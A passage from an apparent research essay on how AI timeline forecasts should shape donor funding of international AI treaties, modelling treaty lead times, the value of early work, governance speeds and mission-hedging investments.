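| Ord, for Forethought | March 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
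| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by a strict definition | Roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |

The last row is approximate because it multiplies the 80% chance of AGI by the experts' chances for each date. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that it has. AI could transform society well before it meets this demanding definition.

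Recent experience is a reason to give the slower forecasts less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In its own survey, the expert panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. These results don't test forecasts for 2050, but they suggest that people who expected slow progress had the weaker record.

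The fast forecasts are unstable, though. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Early in 2026 he gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before the January 2029 presidential inauguration. By November he and his colleagues all gave at least a 35% chance that this would happen by January 2028. A donor who follows these forecasts could start a ten-year project and see the expected timeline change within months.

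### How much is a head start worth?

Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that a treaty is working within *t* years if nobody pays for early work. If AI arrives after *T* years, the treaty comes first with probability *F*(*T*). This probability rises with *T*, so the argument from lead times is right that a treaty is more likely to be ready if AI arrives later.

But a donor pays for a change in that probability. If early work brings the treaty forward by *s* years, the gain is

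*F*(*T* + *s*) − *F*(*T*).

For a small *s*, this is roughly *s* × *f*(*T*), where *f*(*T*) is the chance per year that the treaty would be finished around year *T*. *f*(*T*) is close to zero if AI arrives very soon, because the treaty would be nowhere near ready, and also if AI arrives very late, because the treaty would almost certainly have been working for years.

Early work might instead save a share of the total time. If it saves 10%, a treaty that would have taken *T*/0.9 years now takes *T* years, and the gain is

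*F*(*T*/0.9) − *F*(*T*).

Neither rule is obviously right. A finished treaty draft probably saves about the same number of months however long the rest of the process takes, but a better inspection method could make several stages easier and so save more time in a long negotiation than in a short one.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the time a treaty takes follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. This shape allows for a few very long delays but no negative times. With a median of *m* years and a spread of *σ*,

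*F*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / *σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

A slow treaty takes a median of ten years with a *σ* of 0.7, so its 90% interval runs from about 3 to 32 years. A quick one takes a median of four years with a 90% interval of two to eight, which makes *σ* about 0.42. The quick treaty's figures come from the forecast for a treaty between the United States and China. Using them here means counting from today, as if both governments were already worried enough to negotiate, and treating the treaty as working once they sign it.

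If AI arrives in four years, the slow treaty has a 9.5% chance of being ready in time, or Φ(ln(0.4)/0.7). Saving a year has the same effect as having five years instead of four, so it raises the chance by 6.6 percentage points to 16.1%, or Φ(ln(0.5)/0.7). The table shows the same calculation for AI that arrives in 1, 4, 9 or 19 years (around the end of 2027, 2030, 2035 or 2045), with gains in percentage points.

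| AI arrives in | Slow treaty: chance without early work | Gain if one year saved | Gain if 10% saved | Quick treaty: chance without early work | Gain if one year saved | Gain if 10% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05% | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.05% | 4.9 | 0.07 |
| 4 years | 9.5% | 6.6 | 2.8 | 50% | 20.2 | 9.9 |
| 9 years | 44% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 97% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 19 years | 82% | 1.9 | 3.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

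A year is a lot for one donor to save. But in most of these worlds, saving a tenth of a year would produce roughly a tenth of the gain, so a small donor can still use the table to compare the worlds.

Several results hold whether early work shortens a treaty's lead time by one year or by 10%. The quick treaty gains most when AI arrives in four years and almost nothing when it arrives in nineteen. The slow treaty gains more at nine years than at nineteen, and hardly anything at one year. Its gain at nine years is the same under both rules because each lets a treaty that would have taken ten years finish in nine.

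Other results depend on whether early work saves a fixed year or 10% of the time a treaty takes. If it saves a fixed year, the slow treaty gains over three times as much when AI is four years away as when it is nineteen, but if it saves 10%, the treaty gains slightly more when AI is nineteen years away. The quick treaty's gain of 4.9 points when AI is a year away also nearly disappears under the 10% assumption, because 10% of just over a year is only about six weeks.

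For the slow treaty, the AI arrival time that gives the largest gain also changes. If the money saves a fixed year, the gain peaks at about 7 points when AI arrives in five or six years. If it saves 10% of the lead time, the gain peaks at 6 points when AI arrives in nine and a half years. When AI takes forty years to arrive, the gain is 0.2 points with a fixed year saved and 0.7 points with 10% saved.

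A long wait before governments will negotiate shifts the largest gains from spending now to later AI arrival dates. If governments become willing only after three years, AI that arrives in four years leaves one year for the quick treaty, and the gain from saving a year falls from 20.2 points to 4.9. If AI arrives in nine years, six years are left, and the gain rises from 1.2 points to 7.6. Someone who expects a long wait therefore has a reason to care more about scenarios in which AI arrives slowly, even if the talks themselves would be short.

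The example also assumes that the treaty's timing doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses. Rapid progress might frighten governments into negotiating sooner, which would make treaty work more promising in short timelines than it appears in the table. Or it might make each government more determined to win the race, which would make the work less promising.

### What happens after weighting by AI timelines?

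A donor doesn't know when AI will arrive, so the gain for each arrival time has to be weighted by its probability. The next table uses three invented sets of weights. The short timelines put half the weight on AI arriving in a year, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues. The broad timelines loosely follow Ord's distribution, and the long ones loosely follow the expert panel. Gains are again in percentage points.

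| | Short timelines | Broad timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on AI in 1 year | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Weight on AI in 4 years | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Weight on AI in 9 years | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Weight on AI in 19 years | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| **Slow treaty, one year saved** | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| **Slow treaty, 10% saved** | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| **Quick treaty, one year saved** | 7.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
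| **Quick treaty, 10% saved** | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

If early work saves one year regardless of timeline, its value to the slow treaty barely depends on which timelines the donor believes. Its value to the quick treaty depends on them much more and is greatest if they are short.

The argument from lead times requires AI to be more than a decade away, which in this example is true only in the nineteen-year world. Under the broad timelines, that world accounts for about a quarter of the slow treaty's gain if early work saves a year, and about half if it saves 10%. It accounts for less than 1% of the quick treaty's gain in either case.

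The argument is stronger under the long timelines, where over half of the slow treaty's gain comes from the slow world, mainly because the donor gives that world 80% of the weight. The table also slightly overstates the slow world's contribution, because it uses the nineteen-year world to represent every later date, including those so late that the treaty would almost certainly be ready without help.

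### The chance that no treaty is ever made

The example has so far assumed that governments will eventually make a treaty. Suppose instead that the chance they ever make one is *q*. If early work affects only when the treaty arrives, every gain is multiplied by *q*, so the comparison between worlds stays the same.

Early work might also make a treaty more likely to happen at all. If it raises *q* by *d*, the gain becomes

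*q* × [*F*(*T* + *s*) − *F*(*T*)] + *d* × *F*(*T* + *s*).

The second part keeps rising the later AI arrives, because a treaty that wouldn't otherwise exist has more time to come into operation. Suppose *q* is 50%, and early work raises it to 52% and also saves a year.

| AI arrives in | Slow treaty, gain in percentage points | Quick treaty, gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 2.6 |
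| 4 years | 3.6 | 11.5 |
| 9 years | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 19 years | 2.6 | 2.0 |

When AI arrives slowly, early spending now looks more useful than it did, especially for the quick treaty, where it previously made no difference if AI was nineteen years away. If the main obstacle is that governments don't want a treaty, work that changes their minds could be worth a lot in these slow cases.

But *d* should include only what later work could not achieve. Those two percentage points count as an effect of money spent now only if the chance to persuade governments would pass before another donor took it, or if early work makes later work more effective.

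### How much will other people do later?

The amount of later work was central to an earlier comparison of fast and slow worlds in Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He considered AI safety research and defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the fifty years after that. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of total effort. Under that assumption, an extra researcher adds less if AI arrives later, because many more people will have had time to work on the problem.

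In his first model, the value of work on AI that comes soon (*S*), relative to work on AI that comes later (*L*), is

[*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)].

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how useful present work would be, and *r* is the total effort the problem will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so work on the less likely case was about three times as valuable.

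His second model assumes that work today attracts more work later, so effort grows exponentially. This favors slow worlds, because the growth has longer to continue. The effect of one more unit of work depends on how much work already exists on each problem, for which the median ratio was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

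Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. The individual estimates also varied widely. Those for total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the lowest would reverse the first result. The probability estimate is the most out of date. In 2015 his colleagues thought AI was much less likely to arrive within twenty years than later, whereas Ord's median is now only twelve years away. If the two cases were equally likely and the other medians were unchanged, both models would favour the soon case, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1.

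These models are about research, but the same reasoning applies to treaties. A few donors now pay for much of the preparation, and if AI arrives soon, little else may happen first. If it arrives later, foreign ministries and large foundations would probably join in. Ord, writing for Forethought, similarly thinks that AI governance is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

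He also said early work may be worth less if AI arrives slowly, because much could change before then. By 2035, the United States will have changed presidents at least once more, different companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips. A draft treaty that relies on today's chip supply chain could be useless by then. Training people to write the next draft would probably stay useful longer.

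Another model, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, compares its best spending schedule with steady spending at a low rate. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better if the median date for AGI was 2030, but only 15% better for 2040 and 12% for 2050. So mistakes about timing seem to matter more when AI is close. However, the model represents other people's research poorly, which weakens its results for late dates in particular.

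### What is success worth in each world?

A treaty that arrives in time may do more good in some worlds than in others. Forethought distinguished two ways of improving the long-term future when it compared the 2027, 2035 and 2045 worlds.

*Takeover impact* comes from making AI less likely to seize control from people. Its value is the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be if people kept control. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving the future in which people keep control, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is that improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. A treaty could have both, because limits on AI development might prevent a takeover and also stop one government from gaining overwhelming power.

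Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a very good future if AI didn't take over, in order to compare the value of preventing a takeover in each world. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding major failures in how people think through and combine their values.

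| AI research fully automated by | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Will was far more pessimistic than Mia, but both thought preventing a takeover was worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one. They expected a very fast takeoff to make a concentration of power more likely, and a late one to make an authoritarian China more likely to lead. Forethought put the advantage of 2035 over 2045 at 55–90%. The top of that range looks too high, because the probabilities Mia listed for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce her figure from 93% to about 75%.

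These differences are smaller than many of those in the treaty example, but they also favor the 2035 case. With one year saved, the slow treaty gained about three times as much when AI arrived in 2035 as in 2045. Adjusting for the value of the future raises that ratio to more than five. With 10% saved, the adjustment raises it from 1.6 to at least 2.5. These figures assume that a working treaty reduces the risk of takeover equally in both worlds, and nobody has good evidence on that. Forethought expects the risk to be lower on longer timelines, which would leave less for a treaty to prevent in 2045.

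The advantage of 2035 over 2027 also affects which world people should work on. If the two worlds are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should focus on the 2027 world only if they could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do that, because they can start immediately and there are too few of them.

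Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in the 2027 world, because it takes time to build organisations and train researchers. A later date would let them expand gradually. It would also make a slower takeoff more likely, which might give them a period when they could pay for large amounts of AI labour to work on the problem. Forethought therefore concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away, with direct workers at the near end of that range and funders at the far end.

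That weakens the argument from lead times, at least for treaties meant to prevent a takeover. For trajectory impact, though, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, because a takeover is less likely in those worlds and people are therefore more likely to benefit from the improvement. A donor who mainly wants a treaty to prevent a dictatorship has better reason to focus on worlds where AI arrives slowly.

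This advice covers only which worlds to aim at, so a funder who aims at 2035 still has to decide whether to spend the money now or invest it first. Forethought also admits that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look best in the 2027 world. The 30–50% difference in its estimates is so uncertain that it is a poor reason to abandon a project whose chance of finishing in time is several times higher in one world than in another.

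## What can governance work achieve if AI arrives before a treaty?

Governance work can do some good even if AI arrives before a treaty does. It can change national law and how companies train and test their models. It can leave behind drafts, inspection tools and trained people that governments may need afterwards. Premise 3 of the argument from lead times, that governance work has no value if transformative AI arrives first, leaves out all of these benefits.

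How much that matters depends on when AI arrives. Suppose a working treaty would be worth *V* and has a chance *F* of being ready in time. If it isn't ready, the effort still achieves a share *r* of that value. The expected value of the effort is then

*V* × [*F* + *r* × (1 − *F*)].

Premise 3 sets *r* to zero, which matters most if AI arrives quickly. For a slow treaty with a median lead time of ten years, *F* was 9.5% if AI arrived in four years and 82% if it arrived in nineteen. If *r* is instead 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the effort is worth 28% of *V* in the four-year case, almost three times its value under premise 3. In the nineteen-year case, its value rises only from 82% to 86% of *V*.

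### Which kinds of work take effect soonest?

Companies can change their own rules within weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

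These changes followed a security incident, so they show how fast a company can act, but not that a donor could have persuaded it to act. Company rules can also go out of date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was only then rewriting a safety framework that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. And a company can drop a rule as quickly as it adopted it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down.

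The companies say something similar. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a letter they have backed on "pacing the frontier", which asks governments to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that this was a genuine call to slow down. Whatever Anthropic's motives, no company can use its own policy to prove that its rivals have slowed too.

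National and regional laws take longer but are harder to reverse. California's governor signed a law on the most advanced AI models on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework. The three months between signing and taking effect don't include the time legislators spent on the bill.

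In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The document mostly applied safety procedures that OpenAI already had. The law may therefore have changed OpenAI's practices less than the publication suggests, though it makes those practices harder to abandon quietly.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison fits the slowest treaties better than it fits lawmaking in California, which is faster.

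Draft texts and verification tools have no fixed time to first effect, because they have no effect until somebody uses them. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from a Canadian research centre, is one of several treaty designs that governments could take up. New ideas for verification may also need years of thought. In his interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union proved they had given up bombers by sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from the air. He thinks such an idea comes only after people have worked on a problem for a long time, and that governments also had to become willing to destroy planes they had already built.

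| Work | Time to first effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Weeks to months | The company can reverse it |
| National or regional law | 3 months from signature (California), about 5 years from proposal to enforcement (EU) | It covers one market |
| Draft treaty text | Months to write, then an unknown wait | Governments may never use it |
| Verification tools | Immediate for counting chips, 1–5 years for most hardware | Inspectors need access |
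| New treaty | About 4 years from serious worry to signature, if serious talks follow | Serious talks may never begin |
| New inspectorate | From under 1 year (OPCW) to about 5 years (IAEA) after entry into force | It needs a treaty first |

These times don't all start at the same point, so they give only a rough order. If AI arrives within a year, a donor can expect little except from company policy and laws that are nearly finished. If it takes four years, most of what the table lists is at least possible.

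### Could AI make treaties faster?

Governments could perhaps leave some of the rest until AI is good enough to help, but work on treaties may have to start sooner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a strong version of the idea of waiting, in which people work only on making superintelligence safe and then ask it to solve everything else. They think this fails for treaties, which might take years to negotiate even with superintelligent help. They accept it for some other tasks, such as drug discovery, because there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster.

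They expect technology to speed up much more than institutions will. If AI packed a century of technological progress into ten years, people would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed. For decision-makers, this would be like living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Fixed schedules add to the problem. American regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Terms of office last for years, so voters may choose the leaders who will handle advanced AI long before it arrives. A donor who wants responsible people in those jobs therefore can't wait until it arrives to act.

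In a hypothetical treaty process with four stages that must happen in order, AI makes drafting ten times faster and engineering three times faster.

| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and translation | 6 | 0.6 |
| Building verification tools | 18 | 6 |
| Bargaining | 12 | 12 |
| Ratification | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **48** | **30.6** |

Even if drafting and engineering took no time, the treaty would still take 24 months. If technology moved ten times as fast, those 24 months would bring as much change as 20 years do now.

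AI might also help with bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could send AI delegates that share secrets with each other and then forget everything except the final deal. This would help because a government often can't show why it wants a term without weakening its position. AI could also monitor compliance while revealing less to the other side than a human inspector would.

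But each government would have to believe that its rival's delegate really forgets and that the monitoring software has no hidden functions. Governments took decades to accept foreign inspectors and may take at least as long to accept foreign software. They would also be relying on AI for a treaty that exists because they don't fully trust AI.

Ratification can be quick. The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force eleven weeks after negotiators initialled it. Political will made that possible, and AI can't supply the votes if a parliament is unwilling. It also can't bring forward a fixed election date, or give two rivals the years of experience with each other that might lead them to trust each other.

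Governments could get help from AI sooner if they prepared now. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American and British civil servants who work on sensitive subjects can't easily use the most powerful models. Changing purchasing rules and training staff might bring that help forward by a few months, which could be a long time during a takeoff.

Some agreements may become impossible once AI arrives, because a country that has already won the race has little reason to sign them. Before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Each might prefer a certain 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If the value of a share is the square root of its size, for example, the certain 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2.

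The share *r* therefore differs between kinds of unfinished work. A half-negotiated deal on sharing power could lose nearly all its value as soon as one side pulls ahead, but a working method for inspecting data centers would keep much of its value as long as governments still had data centers to inspect.

### How much time would a takeoff leave?

A treaty that isn't ready when AI first matches human researchers could still help if the takeoff is slow. Suppose AI reaches that point after four years and the takeoff lasts two more. For a quick treaty with a median lead time of four years, the chance of being ready rises from 50% at the start of the takeoff to 83% at the end. For the slow treaty, it rises from 9.5% to 23%. These are large gains, provided a treaty could still work at the end of the takeoff.

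If AI arrives early, the takeoff will probably also be shorter, leaving less time for governance work both before and after AI arrives. Forethought describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. These work at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones first, so an early takeoff would depend mainly on software, while a later one would depend more on building chips.

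MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the takeoff has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Under a related proposal, the United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once an expert panel decides that the takeoff has begun. During that month, it would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons and resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

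A month is very short. The twelve states that settled most of the IAEA's Statute took eight weeks, even with a draft to work from, so the convention would need texts written in advance. According to the proposal, the plan suits a takeoff that lasts several months or a few years, and the United States would need to be more than a month ahead of its rivals. A takeoff of days or weeks could be over before the delegates met.

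Many important decisions may also come after AI arrives. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), the blogger tlevin proposes estimating when the important decisions will be made rather than when the technology will arrive. tlevin uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's figures for how these decisions are spread over time, then weights each period by how much difference a person's work could make in it.

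| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

On Greenblatt's timelines, there is about a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research by March 2031, but he puts 60% of the important decisions after 2032. By his figures, governance still matters after AI arrives. After weighting for leverage, about a third of the total falls after 2032. tlevin took the weights from a survey on a slightly different subject and says they may be completely wrong.

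### Should donors pay for short-timeline work first?

One argument for putting short-timeline work first is that it has to happen now if AI arrives soon. If AI arrives late, donors can fund the slower projects once they know they have time. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney makes the related point that people can switch more easily from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones than the other way round.

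The argument fails when a slow project has no time to spare. To be ready when AI arrives, a project must start no later than the arrival date minus its lead time. If AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median date, a treaty that takes four years must start by 2034, and one that takes ten years must start by 2028. A donor who waits until 2030 to see whether AI is coming soon can still fund the four-year treaty in time, but the ten-year treaty would not be ready until 2040.

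Delaney accepts that some work has to happen in sequence, perhaps including some international agreements, and notes that community building "cannot be speedrun at the end". Forethought likewise warns that donors can't put off all long-timeline work without losing something.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave reasons both for starting work early and for waiting. One reason to wait is nearsightedness, his term for how poorly people see distant problems. Early work may address the wrong risk, or use a method that later tools make obsolete. A reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. Ord was least sure about this effect, because he couldn't tell how many years ahead such work had to start. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

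Ord thought at the time that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately instead of later, but he was working with expert estimates that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now about twelve years, so both the wait and the nearsightedness problem are much smaller. Treaties also seem to involve more steps that must happen in sequence than his business examples do.

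Future AI labour is another reason to postpone some work. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a subject, early research on it loses about half its expected value. This argument applies well to drafting clauses or comparing treaty designs, but poorly to training the officials who will have to judge what the AI produces, because people will still learn at a human pace.

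Delaney gives other reasons to focus on short timelines. Work on them is more neglected, today's companies and politicians will probably be the ones who matter, and if the overall danger is low, most of it may come from unusually early AI. In favor of longer timelines, he notes that many people who work on AI safety are young and will have more influence later, and that a future American government may be more open to regulation than Trump's. He thinks the reasons for focusing on short timelines are somewhat stronger, and suggests aiming at the date by which one thinks AI has roughly a 30% chance of arriving.

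tlevin's weights show how sensitive such conclusions are. Someone could start policy work in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree that makes them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. On Greenblatt's shares, the degree wins narrowly, by 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 to 60. Once tlevin adds the weights for leverage, starting immediately wins by 87 to about 60. A donor who is thinking of funding long training courses faces much the same choice.

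Delaney's advice to focus on one part of the distribution also suits individuals better than large funders, who can pay for several kinds of work at once. Ord told Wiblin that he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two, and would rather have different people specialise in different timelines.

One reader of Delaney suggested a table that rates each kind of work in each timeline. The table below is a rough attempt, with ratings inferred from the lead times above.

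| Work | AI in 1 year | AI in 4 years | AI in 9 years | Can the start wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | High | High | Medium | No, if AI may be close |
| National law | Low | High | High | For a year or two |
| Short draft texts | Low | Medium | Medium | Partly, since texts go out of date |
| Verification tools | Low | High | High | No |
| Training specialists | Low | Medium | High | No |
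| Large new institutions | Low | Low | High | Only if AI is well over a decade away |

Verification tools and national law rate highly in two columns, so they are fairly safe choices for a donor who is unsure when AI will arrive. The most urgent work is also not necessarily the most expensive. Designing a secure processor should cost far less than fitting one to millions of chips, so a donor can fund the design now and delay most of the spending.

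### What should a donor hold in the meantime?

Donors who keep some money for later can invest it using mission hedging. For example, a donor might buy shares in AI companies, because if AI moves faster than expected, the shares should rise just when safety work becomes more urgent.

A model from 2022 tested this idea. It compared two places to put the next dollar: a hedge, such as a basket of AI shares, and a diversified portfolio with the best return for its risk. The main version assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to the speed of AI progress. With *b* for AI progress and *W* for wealth, total value is

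*b* × *u*(*W*),

where *u* rises more slowly as the donor gets richer. An extra dollar is worth *b* × *u*′(*W*), so if *b* doubles, the dollar is worth twice as much.

This assumption came from comparing the search for a way to make AI safe to drawing ideas from an urn. Researchers get only a few draws if AI comes quickly, and each one matters a lot, but if AI comes slowly, somebody else would probably have drawn the same idea later.

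Even so, hedging usually did worse than a global portfolio of shares and bonds. The table shows how closely the hedge had to follow AI progress to beat that portfolio, measured as a correlation, where 1 means the hedge and AI progress moved together perfectly.

| Yearly volatility of AI progress | Correlation the hedge needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Under 10% | No plausible correlation was enough |

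A simple basket of shares had a correlation of only about 0.2, and the likely maximum was 0.5. The diversified portfolio was hard to beat because an investor can borrow to increase its return. In the model, it had an expected return of 5% with 9% volatility, while the hedge had 7% with 25%. An investor who borrowed at 2% to make the diversified portfolio as volatile as the hedge would expect a return of about 10%.

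The model's author was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move more money into hedges, but had serious doubts about the model's assumptions on the value of money, writing "I basically made up these utility functions". Under one alternative, AI goes well only if researchers finish enough work in time, so fast progress could put success out of reach and make an extra dollar less useful. Another version, in which money simply grows until AI arrives, never favoured hedging with reasonable inputs. The market data also predate ChatGPT.

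Long treaty lead times would favour a different hedge. If money for treaties does more good when AI arrives slowly, a donor should want investments that do well in that case. In the next example, fast and slow AI are equally likely. A dollar in AI shares becomes $1.60 if AI is fast and $0.80 if it is slow, while a dollar in other assets becomes $1.00 if AI is fast and $1.40 if it is slow. Both investments average $1.20. The table multiplies each payout by how much good a dollar does in that scenario, then averages the results for each investment.

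| What a dollar is worth | AI shares | Other assets |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much if AI is fast | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Three times as much if AI is slow | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Someone who accepts the argument from lead times should therefore be wary of AI shares. Another reason for caution is that Forethought expects investments in today's leading AI companies to be worth most if AI arrives soon, when donors would struggle to spend the money well. If AI takes longer, those companies may lose much of their value or fall behind new rivals.

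But a hedge only helps with later spending. By the time share prices show that AI is slow, it may be too late to start a treaty that takes ten years, and investment gains can't make up the lost time. Suppose a treaty effort needs $4 million now to train people and design inspection tools, and $6 million after 2030 to build and install the tools. The choice of investments affects only the $6 million. A donor who keeps all $10 million invested may have more money in 2030 but no trained people or designs to spend it on.
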